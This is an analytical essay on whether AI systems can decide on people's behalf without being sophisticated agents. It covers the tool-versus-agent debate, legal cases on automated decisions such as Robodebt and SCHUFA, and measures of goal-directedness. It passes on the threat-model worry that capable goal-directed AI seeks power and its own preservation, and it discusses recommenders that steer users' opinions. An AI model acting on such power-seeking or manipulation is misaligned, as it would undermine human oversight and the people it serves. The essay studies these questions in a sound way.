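# Can AI systems act on people's behalf in decisions without being sophisticated agents?

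## The question, its origin and the terms it needs

A route planner works out the quickest way to an address and shows it to the driver, who may follow it or take another road. A self-driving car also works out a route, perhaps by the same calculation, but the car itself acts on the result by driving there.

For about fifteen years, researchers who worry about very capable AI have argued over how much safety that difference can provide. Some propose that advanced AI should, like the route planner, only inform people and have no goals of its own, because they think the danger starts with goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a current proposal of this kind in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They repeat the standard worry that a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal will tend to seek power and its own preservation, because both are useful for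 reaching that goal.

An old objection to AI designs that rule out agents is that people want more from a machine than information. They want the invoice paid and the savings moved to a better account without having to answer a question each time. If deciding for someone requires an agent, such a design will either disappoint these people or end up including one. The question is therefore whether an AI system can make decisions on people's behalf without being a sophisticated agent.

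### Tools, agents and delegates

A **tool AI** computes and displays information or recommendations but leaves any action to a person. An **oracle** only answers questions, however capable it is. A **predictor** is narrower than either. It is the part of a system that returns probabilities or forecasts and does not select actions.

A predictor only outputs probabilities, but engineers can surround it with a **scaffold**, ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly and turns its outputs into actions. Bengio and colleagues want any agency the system needs to be in this code, where people can read and audit it. The predictor itself should have no preferences about what happens. They try to ensure this through **consequence invariance**, a property of training under which no update depends on a prediction's effects on the world. If a forecast of a bank run helps to start the run, training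 must not reward the predictor for making its forecast come true.

An **agent** selects actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. Agency in this sense comes in degrees. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) reports that Bengio and others define agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals, which depends on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. **Affordances** are the actions a system can take, such as displaying text, sending payments or running code. **Goal-directedness** is how far its behaviour favours some outcomes over others and adapts to bring them about. A system can have much of one and little of the other. A bank's payment server can transfer millions without favouring any outcome, and a chess program is strongly goal-directed even though it can only move pieces.

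*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) uses a different scale, grading systems by the complexity of their goals and surroundings, their adaptability and their autonomy. On this scale, a chatbot on its own is not agentic, but a system that takes one research question and then finds, filters and summarises the literature by itself is. A *sophisticated* agent, which ranks high on any of these scales, pursues broad goals in surroundings that keep changing and works out for itself how to achieve them.

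Industry uses the word "agent" more loosely. *Agentic Enterprise* (2025) uses OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on a user's behalf". A bank standing order that pays the rent every month nearly meets this definition, though it involves no expectation about what will follow. If "agent" means this, anything that decides for people is an agent by definition, and the question is already answered. The question remains open under the narrower sense, in which an agent chooses an action because of the outcome it expects.

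The **principal** is the person or organisation on whose behalf a decision is made. **Delegation** means letting a system's output settle a decision without the principal deciding that case afresh. The system need not carry out the decision. For example, a manager who always hires the applicant her software ranks first has delegated the choice, even if she signs every contract herself. A **delegate** both makes and carries out decisions within an assigned task, and has no goals outside that task. The dispute is over whether a good delegate must also be a sophisticated agent.

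### Karnofsky's contrast and the exchange behind it

The modern dispute began when Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had to decide whether to recommend the Singularity Institute. The charity expected a superintelligent AI to maximise some goal, and wanted someone to work out beforehand how to make that goal a good one. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute had overlooked a simpler option. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can ignore it or change the settings.

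He then described two programs that share their first step. Each calculates, from an existing data set D, which action A would maximise some parameter P. In its second step the tool summarises the calculation for the user: what A is, what it would probably lead to on the way, which other actions also score well. The agent's second step is to execute A. In the notation of decision theory, with U for a measure of what the user wants and f for a function that predicts the outcome of an action, both programs compute

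a* = the action a for which U(f(a, D)) is greatest,

and then one reports a* while the other does a*.

*Tools versus agents*, a later discussion of the contrast, gives a deliberately crude example. Someone asks a program how to prevent human suffering, and it produces two plans. One is to kill everybody, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. If the program is a tool, a person reads both plans before anything happens, whereas an agent carries out whichever plan scored higher.

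Karnofsky argued that his tool has two advantages over an agent. First, a person decides whether to act on its calculation. Wherever programmers can separate the first step from the second, he argued, they can make the second step report the result instead of executing it, and most software already allows this. Second, neither step instructs the tool to bring anything about, so he saw no reason to expect it to trick its user, though it may well misread a question and rank the wrong option first. He granted that one could fit a utility function to the behaviour of Google Maps, as to any set of actions, but claimed that no such parameter drives the program. For the same reason, he distinguished his tool from the oracles in the institute's discussions, which he took to be agents locked in a box or agents built to want to answer helpfully.

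His tool is still a planner, since it searches for the best action but does not take it. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose does less. It keeps something like f, and the scaffold does any choosing. The two designs can therefore lead to different results when people ask for decisions.

The contrast had grown out of a telephone conversation on 10 May 2011 and six weeks of emails between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer sympathetic to the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky's central question was why a computer that can calculate how the world would respond to various actions shouldn't just print the result. He sent a few lines of pseudocode that ended in a command to report the leading action. Tallinn's main reply was that such a system would be unstable, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program to it and get a powerful optimiser. He also borrowed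 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's division of advanced AI into oracles that answer questions, genies that fulfil wishes and sovereigns with an open-ended mandate to operate in the world, and he thought the step from oracle to the other two was rather easy.

Karnofsky accepted that the extension was probably easy to program but doubted that people would want it. He wrote that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Tallinn argued that groups with rival systems would be under strong pressure to cut the time a system spends waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but disagreed about its importance, arguing that a reckless owner of such a tool could already gain control of the world by following its advice.

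By the end they were very far apart. Tallinn summed up Karnofsky's position as a better than 99% chance that the first artificial general intelligence would be a tool of this kind, would have no harmful side effects, and would not be used to build another kind of system. Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his view but might be close enough. Tallinn himself put the chance of all three at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky thought the gap had less to do with computer science than with philosophy and with intuitions about how people would use a particular sort of AI, which still seems true of much of the later debate.

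Some people had told Karnofsky that teams would choose to build agents to outrace each other, and he responded to this intuition in his May 2012 essay. He argued that a programmer who launched an agent for that reason would be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to stop and apply a theory of friendly goals. The remedy he proposed was security against such launches. But he did not expect people to review every step forever. A tool that needed more data could propose how to collect it, and its makers could drop some of the human reviews once these steps had been shown to work. In a comment later that year, he described a cycle in which people examine a program's plans, adjust the program and carry out the plans themselves, until it reliably produces good ones, "at which point more automation may be called for".

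Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the starting picture was wrong. He pointed out that most software does not make suggestions to anyone. A computer reallocates its memory without human approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the small part of software that interacts with them and forget the rest. He argued that in most cases getting human advice is too burdensome or adds too little, and that AI programmers would generally rather build a self-driving car than "just" a map. He also denied that reporting a plan is a trivial last line of code, because a program that must explain its plan needs some way of choosing among explanations. He admitted that he had not got far in saying precisely what one gains when a human approves a machine's suggestion.

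Readers drew a blunter conclusion. "Tools won't remain mere tools for long," wrote a commenter under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of that part of the essay, and Gwern made much the same claim in the title of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Karnofsky's own views also changed. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), published on the website of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he went on to lead, he recalled that he had once thought the tool–agent distinction was a strong candidate for why experts seemed unconcerned about AI. He changed his mind about the experts after getting to know the field better.

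### The delegation objection in two forms

Two arguments run together in these exchanges, and both go by the name of the **delegation objection** in what follows. The older one concerns what a system must be able to do, and it is the capability form:

- C1. People will hand decisions over to AI systems.
- C2. Deciding well on someone's behalf takes an agent.
- C3. Therefore a tool-only design must either forgo delegation or become an agent.

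Recent writers have given economic reasons for C1. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the drive to scale makes it privately rational to deploy AI without verifying its work. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect any cognitive tasks that still need humans to become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them too. People also cannot stay involved simply by checking everything. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), continuous review of agentic AI's many small actions would defeat the autonomy for which people deploy it.

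*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states C2 briefly, saying that tools evolve toward agency because complex real tasks require autonomous optimisation under uncertainty. A tool can execute the instruction "Send this email", but "Increase customer satisfaction" specifies only an outcome, so someone or something has to work out how to achieve it.

C3 only sets out two alternatives. A hospital could use a diagnostic tool for decades without delegating decisions to it, and be satisfied with that. To conclude that tool-only designs fail, we also need the premise that forgoing delegation is too disadvantageous to last, which Tallinn's appeal to competitive pressure was meant to support.

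The dependence form needs no agent at all:

- D1. People who have good advice at hand come to follow it as a matter of routine.
- D2. Advice that people routinely follow already decides.
- D3. Therefore the human's control is nominal, although no agent exists.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the non-agentic design that Bengio and colleagues now defend, concedes that an oracle's answers still affect the world because they inform users who act in it. The newsletter writer benjosaur goes further in *Does the human still make the decision?*, using the example of a LinkedIn reminder about a contact's new job. LinkedIn fills in the congratulations and you press send. You make the final decision, but earlier automated steps have already fixed what there is to decide. Michael Schrage, in a white paper on delegation described by the MIT Initiative on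 the Digital Economy, thinks the effect accumulates, because each delegated decision transfers a little human agency to a machine and people keep only the kinds of judgment they practise.

To count against tools, the dependence form (D3) also needs the premise that their safety depended on the human's control. Karnofsky had claimed that tools were safer both because a person stands between their output and any action and because they have no motive. D3 challenges only the claim about the person.

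One can deny any of these premises, but only by defending another claim. To deny C1, one would have to show that people keep decisions for themselves even when a machine would decide well and cheaply, or that laws and institutions can make them do so. Showing that people ought to keep these decisions would not be enough.

Anyone who denies C2 needs cases in which a system makes decisions well without selecting actions for their expected outcomes. Some of these must be decisions people care about, since nobody doubts that a system can do this with standing orders. A weaker denial is that deciding well may take some agency, but so little, or agency so confined to one task, that it doesn't bring the dangers of sophisticated agents. Anyone defending this view has to say how much agency a given decision needs, and then show that the system can be kept to that amount once people start adding to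 it. Defenders of tools must also address the disadvantage of not delegating. They must show either that a person with a good adviser remains nearly as effective as a machine acting alone, or that whoever bears the disadvantage will continue to bear it.

D1 is an empirical claim, and evidence that people notice and reject bad advice would count against it. Evidence that people usually accept advice would not prove it, because accepting good advice is usually right. The denial of D2 also depends on whether people would reject bad advice. Someone who follows a route planner every morning may still be in control if she would ignore it when it sent her towards a flooded road, even if that has never happened. Anyone who denies that a tool's safety ever depended on human control must show that advice with no goal behind it stays safe when nobody checks it, even when the advice is accidentally wrong.

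The two forms are in some tension. According to D2, a mere tool already decides for the people who follow it, so something that is not an agent is deciding on someone's behalf. C2 can then be true only if the tool decides badly, or if "deciding" in C2 includes something the tool doesn't do, such as carrying the decision through when circumstances change. A critic who uses both forms at once has to say which of these conditions holds.

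## Decisions already handed to systems that are not agents

A decision consists of several jobs, and people have long given some of these jobs to machines. Premise C2, that deciding well on someone's behalf takes an agent, sounds most plausible when we picture a decision as a single act.

### The steps of a decision

Engineers who automate cockpits and control rooms have to choose which jobs to hand over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, tried to give them an objective basis for this choice. They started from the observation that automation changes what people do and doesn't simply replace them. They distinguish four types of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. Each type can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system can do all of the analysis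 and none of the implementation. When selecting an action, a computer at a low level lists the options. At a middle level it recommends one and carries it out if the person approves, and near the top it acts first and informs the person afterwards.

Assessing the delegation objection requires dividing a decision slightly more finely, into six steps: gather information, predict what each option would lead to, value those outcomes, select an option, execute it, and review the result. Predicting and valuing are separate steps because a predictor estimates outcomes without valuing them. Review is included because someone who can catch and reverse a bad decision has delegated less than someone who can't.

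Three familiar systems take over quite different steps.

| Step | Thermostat | Credit score | Standing order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information | The device reads the temperature | The agency's software collects payment records | The bank's software checks the date |
| Predict | No prediction | The software estimates the chance of repayment | No prediction |
| Value outcomes | The owner sets a temperature | The lender | The customer, when setting it up |
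| Select | The device switches the heating on or off | The lender | The customer, once for every month |
| Execute | The device | The lender | The bank's software |
| Review | The owner, if the room feels wrong | The lender, or an applicant who complains | The customer, from the bank statement |

The thermostat and the standing order act without anyone's approval, but neither predicts anything. A standing order will go on paying the landlord after the tenant has moved out. A thermostat is slightly goal-directed, since it pushes the room towards 20 degrees whatever the weather. But if someone leaves a window open, it will keep the heating on all night, because it has no information about windows and can only operate one switch. The credit score, by contrast, may predict very well, but someone else has to act on the prediction.

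In all three cases, people decide what matters. They may decide only once, years before the machine acts, as when a customer chooses paying the rent on time over keeping the money in the account for another week.

### Acting without being asked

The software listed in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* is harder for defenders of C2 to dismiss than thermostats, which they can say nobody cares much about. Yudkowsky listed it in answer to Karnofsky, but it also bears on whether a system must be an agent to decide for someone.

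When a computer runs short of memory, its operating system moves data that no program has used lately onto the disk. An engine controller measures the oxygen in the exhaust and adjusts the fuel many times a second. Yudkowsky also mentioned dynamic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, and factory robots, which do the work themselves instead of telling a worker how to move through blinking lights on a bracelet. The simplest kind of trading program buys in one market and sells in another whenever the price gap exceeds the fees.

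These systems act on someone's behalf, and some of their decisions matter a great deal, such as how to brake when a car skids on a wet road. They don't pursue broad goals or work out new ways of reaching them. In everyday talk of "agents", people confuse acting unprompted, acting for somebody else and having goals of one's own. A car's stability controller does the first two but has no goals of its own. So acting unprompted is no evidence that a system is a sophisticated agent.

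The examples show little more than that. Engineers know in advance what a good fuel mixture is, a sensor shows almost at once whether the engine has it, and the next adjustment can correct a bad one. Trading programs fit less well, because a later adjustment can't undo a completed trade, and a program that forecasts prices and revises its own strategy is closer to an agent than one that compares two prices.

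Yudkowsky's explanation for such software was that asking people takes resources and brings little benefit. He thought programs that do ask for human help were exceptions, found mainly where people can do something that machines can't yet. In some work on theorem proving, for instance, a person supplies a middle step by suggesting the route to a proof, and the program does the rest. If this explanation is right, each step goes to whoever can do it better or with fewer resources, and a machine can take over another step without acquiring goals of its own. Something may still change when one system takes over nearly all the steps.

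### A lending rule

A loan is a decision that people care about, and a program can make it from application to payment. Suppose that a lender gains 100 when a borrower repays and loses 900 when a borrower defaults. Refusing an applicant gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability of default, the expected gain from approving a loan is

(1 − p) × 100 − p × 900 = 100 − 1000p,

which is above zero when p is below 0.10. The program collects the applicant's records, passes them to a predictor, approves the loan if the predicted risk is below 0.10, and sends the money. An applicant with a risk of 0.04 has an expected value to the lender of 60 and gets the loan. At a risk of 0.15 the expected value is −50, so the program refuses. No employee looks at either application.

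The predictor's forecast for an applicant would be the same whether the lender stood to gain 10 or 500 from a good loan. The lender's preferences are all in the numbers that people chose beforehand, which they can change without changing the predictor. With a gain of G and a loss of L, the threshold is G / (G + L). If the lender starts taking collateral and so loses only 400 on a default, the threshold rises to 100 / 500, or 0.20, and the applicant with a risk of 0.15 now gets the loan.

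People can also put in values that have nothing to do with profit. Suppose the lender's directors keep the original figures but decide that turning away someone who would have repaid is a harm, and that they would give up 50 to avoid it. Refusing then has an expected cost of 50 × (1 − p), and approving is better when

100 − 1000p > −50 × (1 − p),

that is, when p is below one seventh, or about 0.14. An applicant with a risk of 0.12, whom the old rule would have refused, now gets a loan on exactly the same forecast.

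Someone might object that this program is an agent after all, since it picks whichever action has the better expected outcome. One could answer that the program only compares a number with 0.10, and that people did the reasoning about outcomes when they derived the threshold. I don't think much hangs on that answer,

 because a program that calculated both expected values afresh for every applicant would make identical decisions. It is simpler to concede that the assembled system has a little agency and ask how much. It has two actions available, and it looks one step ahead, to the repayment of a single loan. It does not look for other ways to raise the lender's income, such as frightening borrowers or lobbying the regulator, because its options are "approve" and "refuse" and no part of it generates new ones. For this decision, at least, C2 is true only if "agent" covers something very modest.

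How well the program decides depends on how accurate the forecasts are. If applicants with a predicted default risk of 8% actually default 13% of the time, the lender loses an average of 30 on each of their loans instead of gaining the expected 20. Over ten thousand such loans it loses 300,000, and the program will keep approving them until someone compares the forecasts with how often borrowers defaulted. The rule also doesn't cover applicants whose circumstances its makers never imagined, and some tasks consist almost entirely of such unforeseen cases.

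### Who decides, according to the law

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action, or respond to electronic records, without a person reviewing it. Under the act, two such programs can form a binding contract with each other even if no person knew about it or read the terms.

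In their official comment on the Act, the drafters described an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it and held that person responsible for the results, since "the tool has no independent volition of its own". Despite its name, an electronic agent in American contract law is therefore closer to a delegate. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and not just automatically, and left courts room to reconsider the definition if that happened.

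Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, worry that talk of AI agents will undo this allocation of responsibility. They argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to machines, not a property a system has more or less of, and that companies have an incentive to encourage the attribution because it can shift blame for a bad outcome from the company to the model. Their warning about blame seems right, and it fits the drafters' insistence on calling the program a tool. But one can accept the warning and still speak of degrees of agency, because the number of actions a lending program can take and how far ahead it calculates don't depend on what anyone calls it.

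Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

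The Article left open what counts as a decision. A German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA had sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her what her score was and, in broad terms, how it calculates scores, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions, an argument that the maker of any advisory tool could use.

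The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that "decision" is a broad enough term to include a calculated probability. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refuse a consumer's application when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that where a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise, the CJEU reasoned, the agency would owe applicants no explanation, because it had decided nothing, and the bank would generally be unable to give one, because it did not know how the agency had arrived at the score.

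Commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that much of this depends on the factual finding about refusals. It seems to follow that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another bank weighs it against other evidence. The classification depends on what people do with the score, and it would not change if SCHUFA replaced its model with a far more capable one.

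The judges accepted something close to premise D2 of the dependence form, that advice people routinely follow already amounts to a decision. Their test is easier to pass, because they asked how often a low score leads to a refusal and not whether a bank would have noticed an absurd score. That makes sense for protecting applicants, who go without the loan whether or not the bank would have noticed. According to D3, people whom a system advises have also lost control of their own decisions, but the judges' test does not establish that the banks had lost control of their lending.

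The Court of Justice ruled on the subject again in February 2025, after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data, and that providing a complicated formula would not be enough.

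In Australia, judges have disagreed about whether a decision can be made without anyone thinking about it. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, which his accountant asked the office to waive. An official named Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system produced and sent a letter, which he did not read, offering to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, "inclusive of" interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then maintained that it had never decided on the interest, and eventually waived only a small part of it.

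Two of the three judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) agreed with the office. They accepted that Pintarich had read the letter in its natural sense and that the outcome might look unfair. But they held that a decision to waive the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, so the letter could not express one. In terms of the six steps, a machine had executed an option that nobody had selected.

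Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation that a decision involves human mental processes was fast becoming "an artefact of the past". He noted that government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, and that a 2011 Act on business names allowed a computer program's decision to stand as the agency's own. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. He also doubted the majority's view that such mix-ups were unlikely to happen often, because human and automated decision-making had come to depend so much on each other. *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reported that in October 2018 the High Court refused Pintarich permission to appeal.

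A later ruling moved towards Kerr's position. An official at Australia's online safety regulator sent the platform X a "complaint alert" about a user's post, and X blocked the post in Australia. The official had not intended to use her legal power to order the post's removal, but a tribunal found that she had in effect done so. In *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (February 2026), the Federal Court of Australia upheld the tribunal's decision. Justice Horan explained that whether someone has made a reviewable decision depends on the objective circumstances, including what the message reasonably conveyed, and that the official's intention is not decisive.

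*Actions speak louder than intent*, an account by the law firm Moray & Agnew, notes that Horan distinguished *Pintarich*, partly because that case arose under a different statute. It adds that *Pintarich* still stands but now calls for caution. *Baumgarten* concerned an official's message, not an automated decision, so it doesn't establish what a program can decide. But if an official can make a decision without intending to, it becomes harder to explain why a program would need intentions to make one.

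Australia's government has tried to address this difficulty through legislation. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, a 2026 bill on disability insurance would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", a term that covers exercising a discretion and even forming a state of mind. This legal fiction is useful to the agency because it supplies in law the mental process that the *Pintarich* majority found missing. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill would automate judgements that the law ordinarily relies on people to make, and would make the results harder to review. A private member's bill that Kate Chaney introduced that September takes the opposite approach. According to the machine-written summary on OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would generally bar automating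 discretionary judgements, with exceptions.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

From 2015, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Entitlement depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight, but the scheme took the person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year.

Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, A$26,000 in total, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half. Averaging her income over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have been working while she claimed benefits. The system would compare this false income with the truthful reports she had made at the time and calculate a debt. She then had to prove that she didn't owe it, perhaps with payslips that were several years old.

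This calculation is simple arithmetic, with no forecast, no search for the best action, and nothing that could count as a goal. In 2019, Justice Jennifer Davies of the Federal Court examined one of the debts and found that the government could not have been satisfied that the person owed the alleged amount, according to iTnews' *Federal Court bins Robodebt’s defective algorithm*. When the same court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. A Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that the averaging did not comply with the Social Security Act, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. *Automated Decision-Making in Government*, a policy paper from an Australian member of parliament, lists the consequences as including financial hardship, mental distress and,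 in some cases, links to self-harm and suicide.

Michigan had a similar experience with MiDAS, software that its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' reports. When the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within about ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, and the state could collect it by seizing wages and tax refunds.

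The agency stopped these automatic findings in 2015 and later reviewed the cases. Of about 40,000 fraud findings that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong. Of about 22,600 others in which staff had played some part, 44% were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so staff involvement may not explain the whole difference, and 44% is still a high error rate. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by claimants.

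These two cases show that a system without goals can still ruin people. Automation let officials apply a bad rule to tens or hundreds of thousands of people before anyone stopped it. The harm differs from the kind that Bengio and colleagues fear from agents, since neither program hid its errors or tried to stop officials from switching it off. Robodebt lasted for years because people in government kept it running. A court could expose the fault by examining a single debt, because the program had calculated the others the same way.

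Correcting such a rule still requires someone who can overrule it. In November 2025 Australia made an assessment tool compulsory in aged care. Human assessors collect the data, and the tool classifies how much support each person can receive. iTnews reports that some people whose health had worsened asked for a reassessment and received a lower level of support, and that the assessors could not override the result. By mid-2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgement, though the lower house had yet to vote on it.

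People also need to know that a program made a decision before they can challenge it on that ground. Australia's information commissioner examined 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they did so, IDM reports. A new duty to describe automated decisions in privacy policies takes effect on 10 December 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025).

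## Which decisions need an agent

The lending program needs very little agency because it only has to choose between two options. Someone rebooking a cancelled flight has more options, and someone negotiating a contract has to invent them along the way. We need a way to tell how much agency a system has before we can judge whether such work needs an agent.

### Two definitions of agency

In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe the approach of LawZero, the research organisation that Bengio founded. They rate a system by its affordances (the ways it can act), its goal-directedness and its intelligence, meaning its skill at learning, remembering and drawing inferences. They count a system as highly agentic only if it scores high on all three, so they expect that taking any one away removes much of the risk. A highly intelligent system with strong goals can't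 affect the world if it has no way to act, and a system with many ways to act but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. This reasoning applies better to power-seeking than to mistakes, since Robodebt had no goals and still did harm by issuing mistaken debts.

On this account, a classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no goal, because it favours no outcome. But Fornasiere and colleagues think the classifier acquires a preference if its makers artificially give one class double weight.

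The lending program shows what such a preference can do. Suppose the makers of its predictor count every default twice during training. For applicants whose true risk is p, defaults then have a weight of 2p and repayments a weight of 1 − p, so the predictor learns to report

2p / (2p + 1 − p) = 2p / (1 + p).

An applicant with a true risk of 0.06 now gets a forecast of about 0.11. The threshold is still 0.10, so the program refuses her, even though her loan would have earned the lender 40 on average. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold to about 0.05, but nobody could tell by reading the lending rule.

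*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects. A policy is the rule linking what a system observes to what it does. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

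Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the right only 10% of the time. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has had enough trials to learn this will go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. A mouse that turns right whatever happens isn't trying to get the cheese in this sense, even if it usually gets it.

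A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching on the device in a cold room even if someone had replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have wired it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass when considered together. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The finished policy is frozen and usually fails, but the training process would have produced a different policy if the world had worked differently. They think a search for goal-directed behaviour often has to include the creation process, because simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from it.

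### A credit score, a driverless car and an assistant

A credit-scoring formula has almost no agency under either definition. It only outputs a number, and if its makers trained it only to match repayment records, it favours no outcome. If banks began lending only to people with low scores, the formula would keep producing the same scores, so it fails the causal test by itself. The credit agency's staff would presumably notice and revise it, so the formula and staff together pass.

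But it can be hard to tell whether a system that only produces numbers or lists has a goal. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to make content recommenders safer by having them maximise *predicted* clicks instead of actual ones, with the predictions based on a model of the user's original opinions. This was meant to remove any incentive to change those opinions. But if engineers build the model from records of how past users reacted to recommendations, a change in how people react will change the predictions and therefore the recommendations. The recommender would still be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

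A driverless car ranks much higher than a credit score on LawZero's scale because it can steer and brake, favours arriving over crashing, and can anticipate what other drivers will do. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, argue that such cars need considerable autonomy, because no taxi passenger could specify every action on the way and there is no time to consult a person just before an accident. They prefer to describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, including representing the surroundings, planning a sequence of actions and learning from unexpected outcomes. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust has some of these capacities to a low degree. A car can plan well and still take its destination from the passenger, and Chai and Railton note that most current AI systems similarly get their end goals from people.

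The causal test gives a less definite answer for the car. Brakes have a weaker effect on ice, and a well-designed car brakes earlier there. One engineer could say the car adapts its policy to a change in what braking does. Another could say the policy hasn't changed, because it always included braking early when the sensors detect ice. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the model includes. A change that the makers never planned for, such as a fault that makes the brakes pull to the left, would be a more telling test. A car that learned to compensate within a few seconds would pass by itself, but a car with a fixed policy would pass only if its training process were counted as part of the system.

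Language-model assistants are even harder to classify. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict human text has no goal as a predictor, but that further training or a scaffold can easily give it one. The model can also behave like an agent just by imitating the people who wrote its training text, since they had goals.

An assistant can adapt when told that its actions have new consequences, even though its weights usually stay fixed after training, like those of a frozen policy. If a bug made the "archive" button delete messages and the "delete" button archive them, a competent email assistant that was told about it would swap its use of the buttons, as a human secretary would. Kenton and colleagues classify people as agents because people usually adapt in this way. By the same reasoning, an assistant can pass the causal test by itself, at least for changes that someone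 mentions or that it can discover. People who use one to renew a subscription are therefore using a system with much more agency than the task needs.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Several researchers have tried to measure how strongly a language model pursues a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate this from how capable the model is, since a model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't make full use of what it can do. They define goal-directedness as

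GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average score, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R* is the score the model would get by using its relevant abilities fully. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of its blocks. If random pairs average 15 cm, full use of its abilities would average 17 cm and the model actually averages 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

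The models could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contained random error. To estimate R*, the researchers tested skills such as measuring and planning separately, then simulated a model that made full use of them together. All the models measured less when measuring was only the first part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not eliminate the gap.

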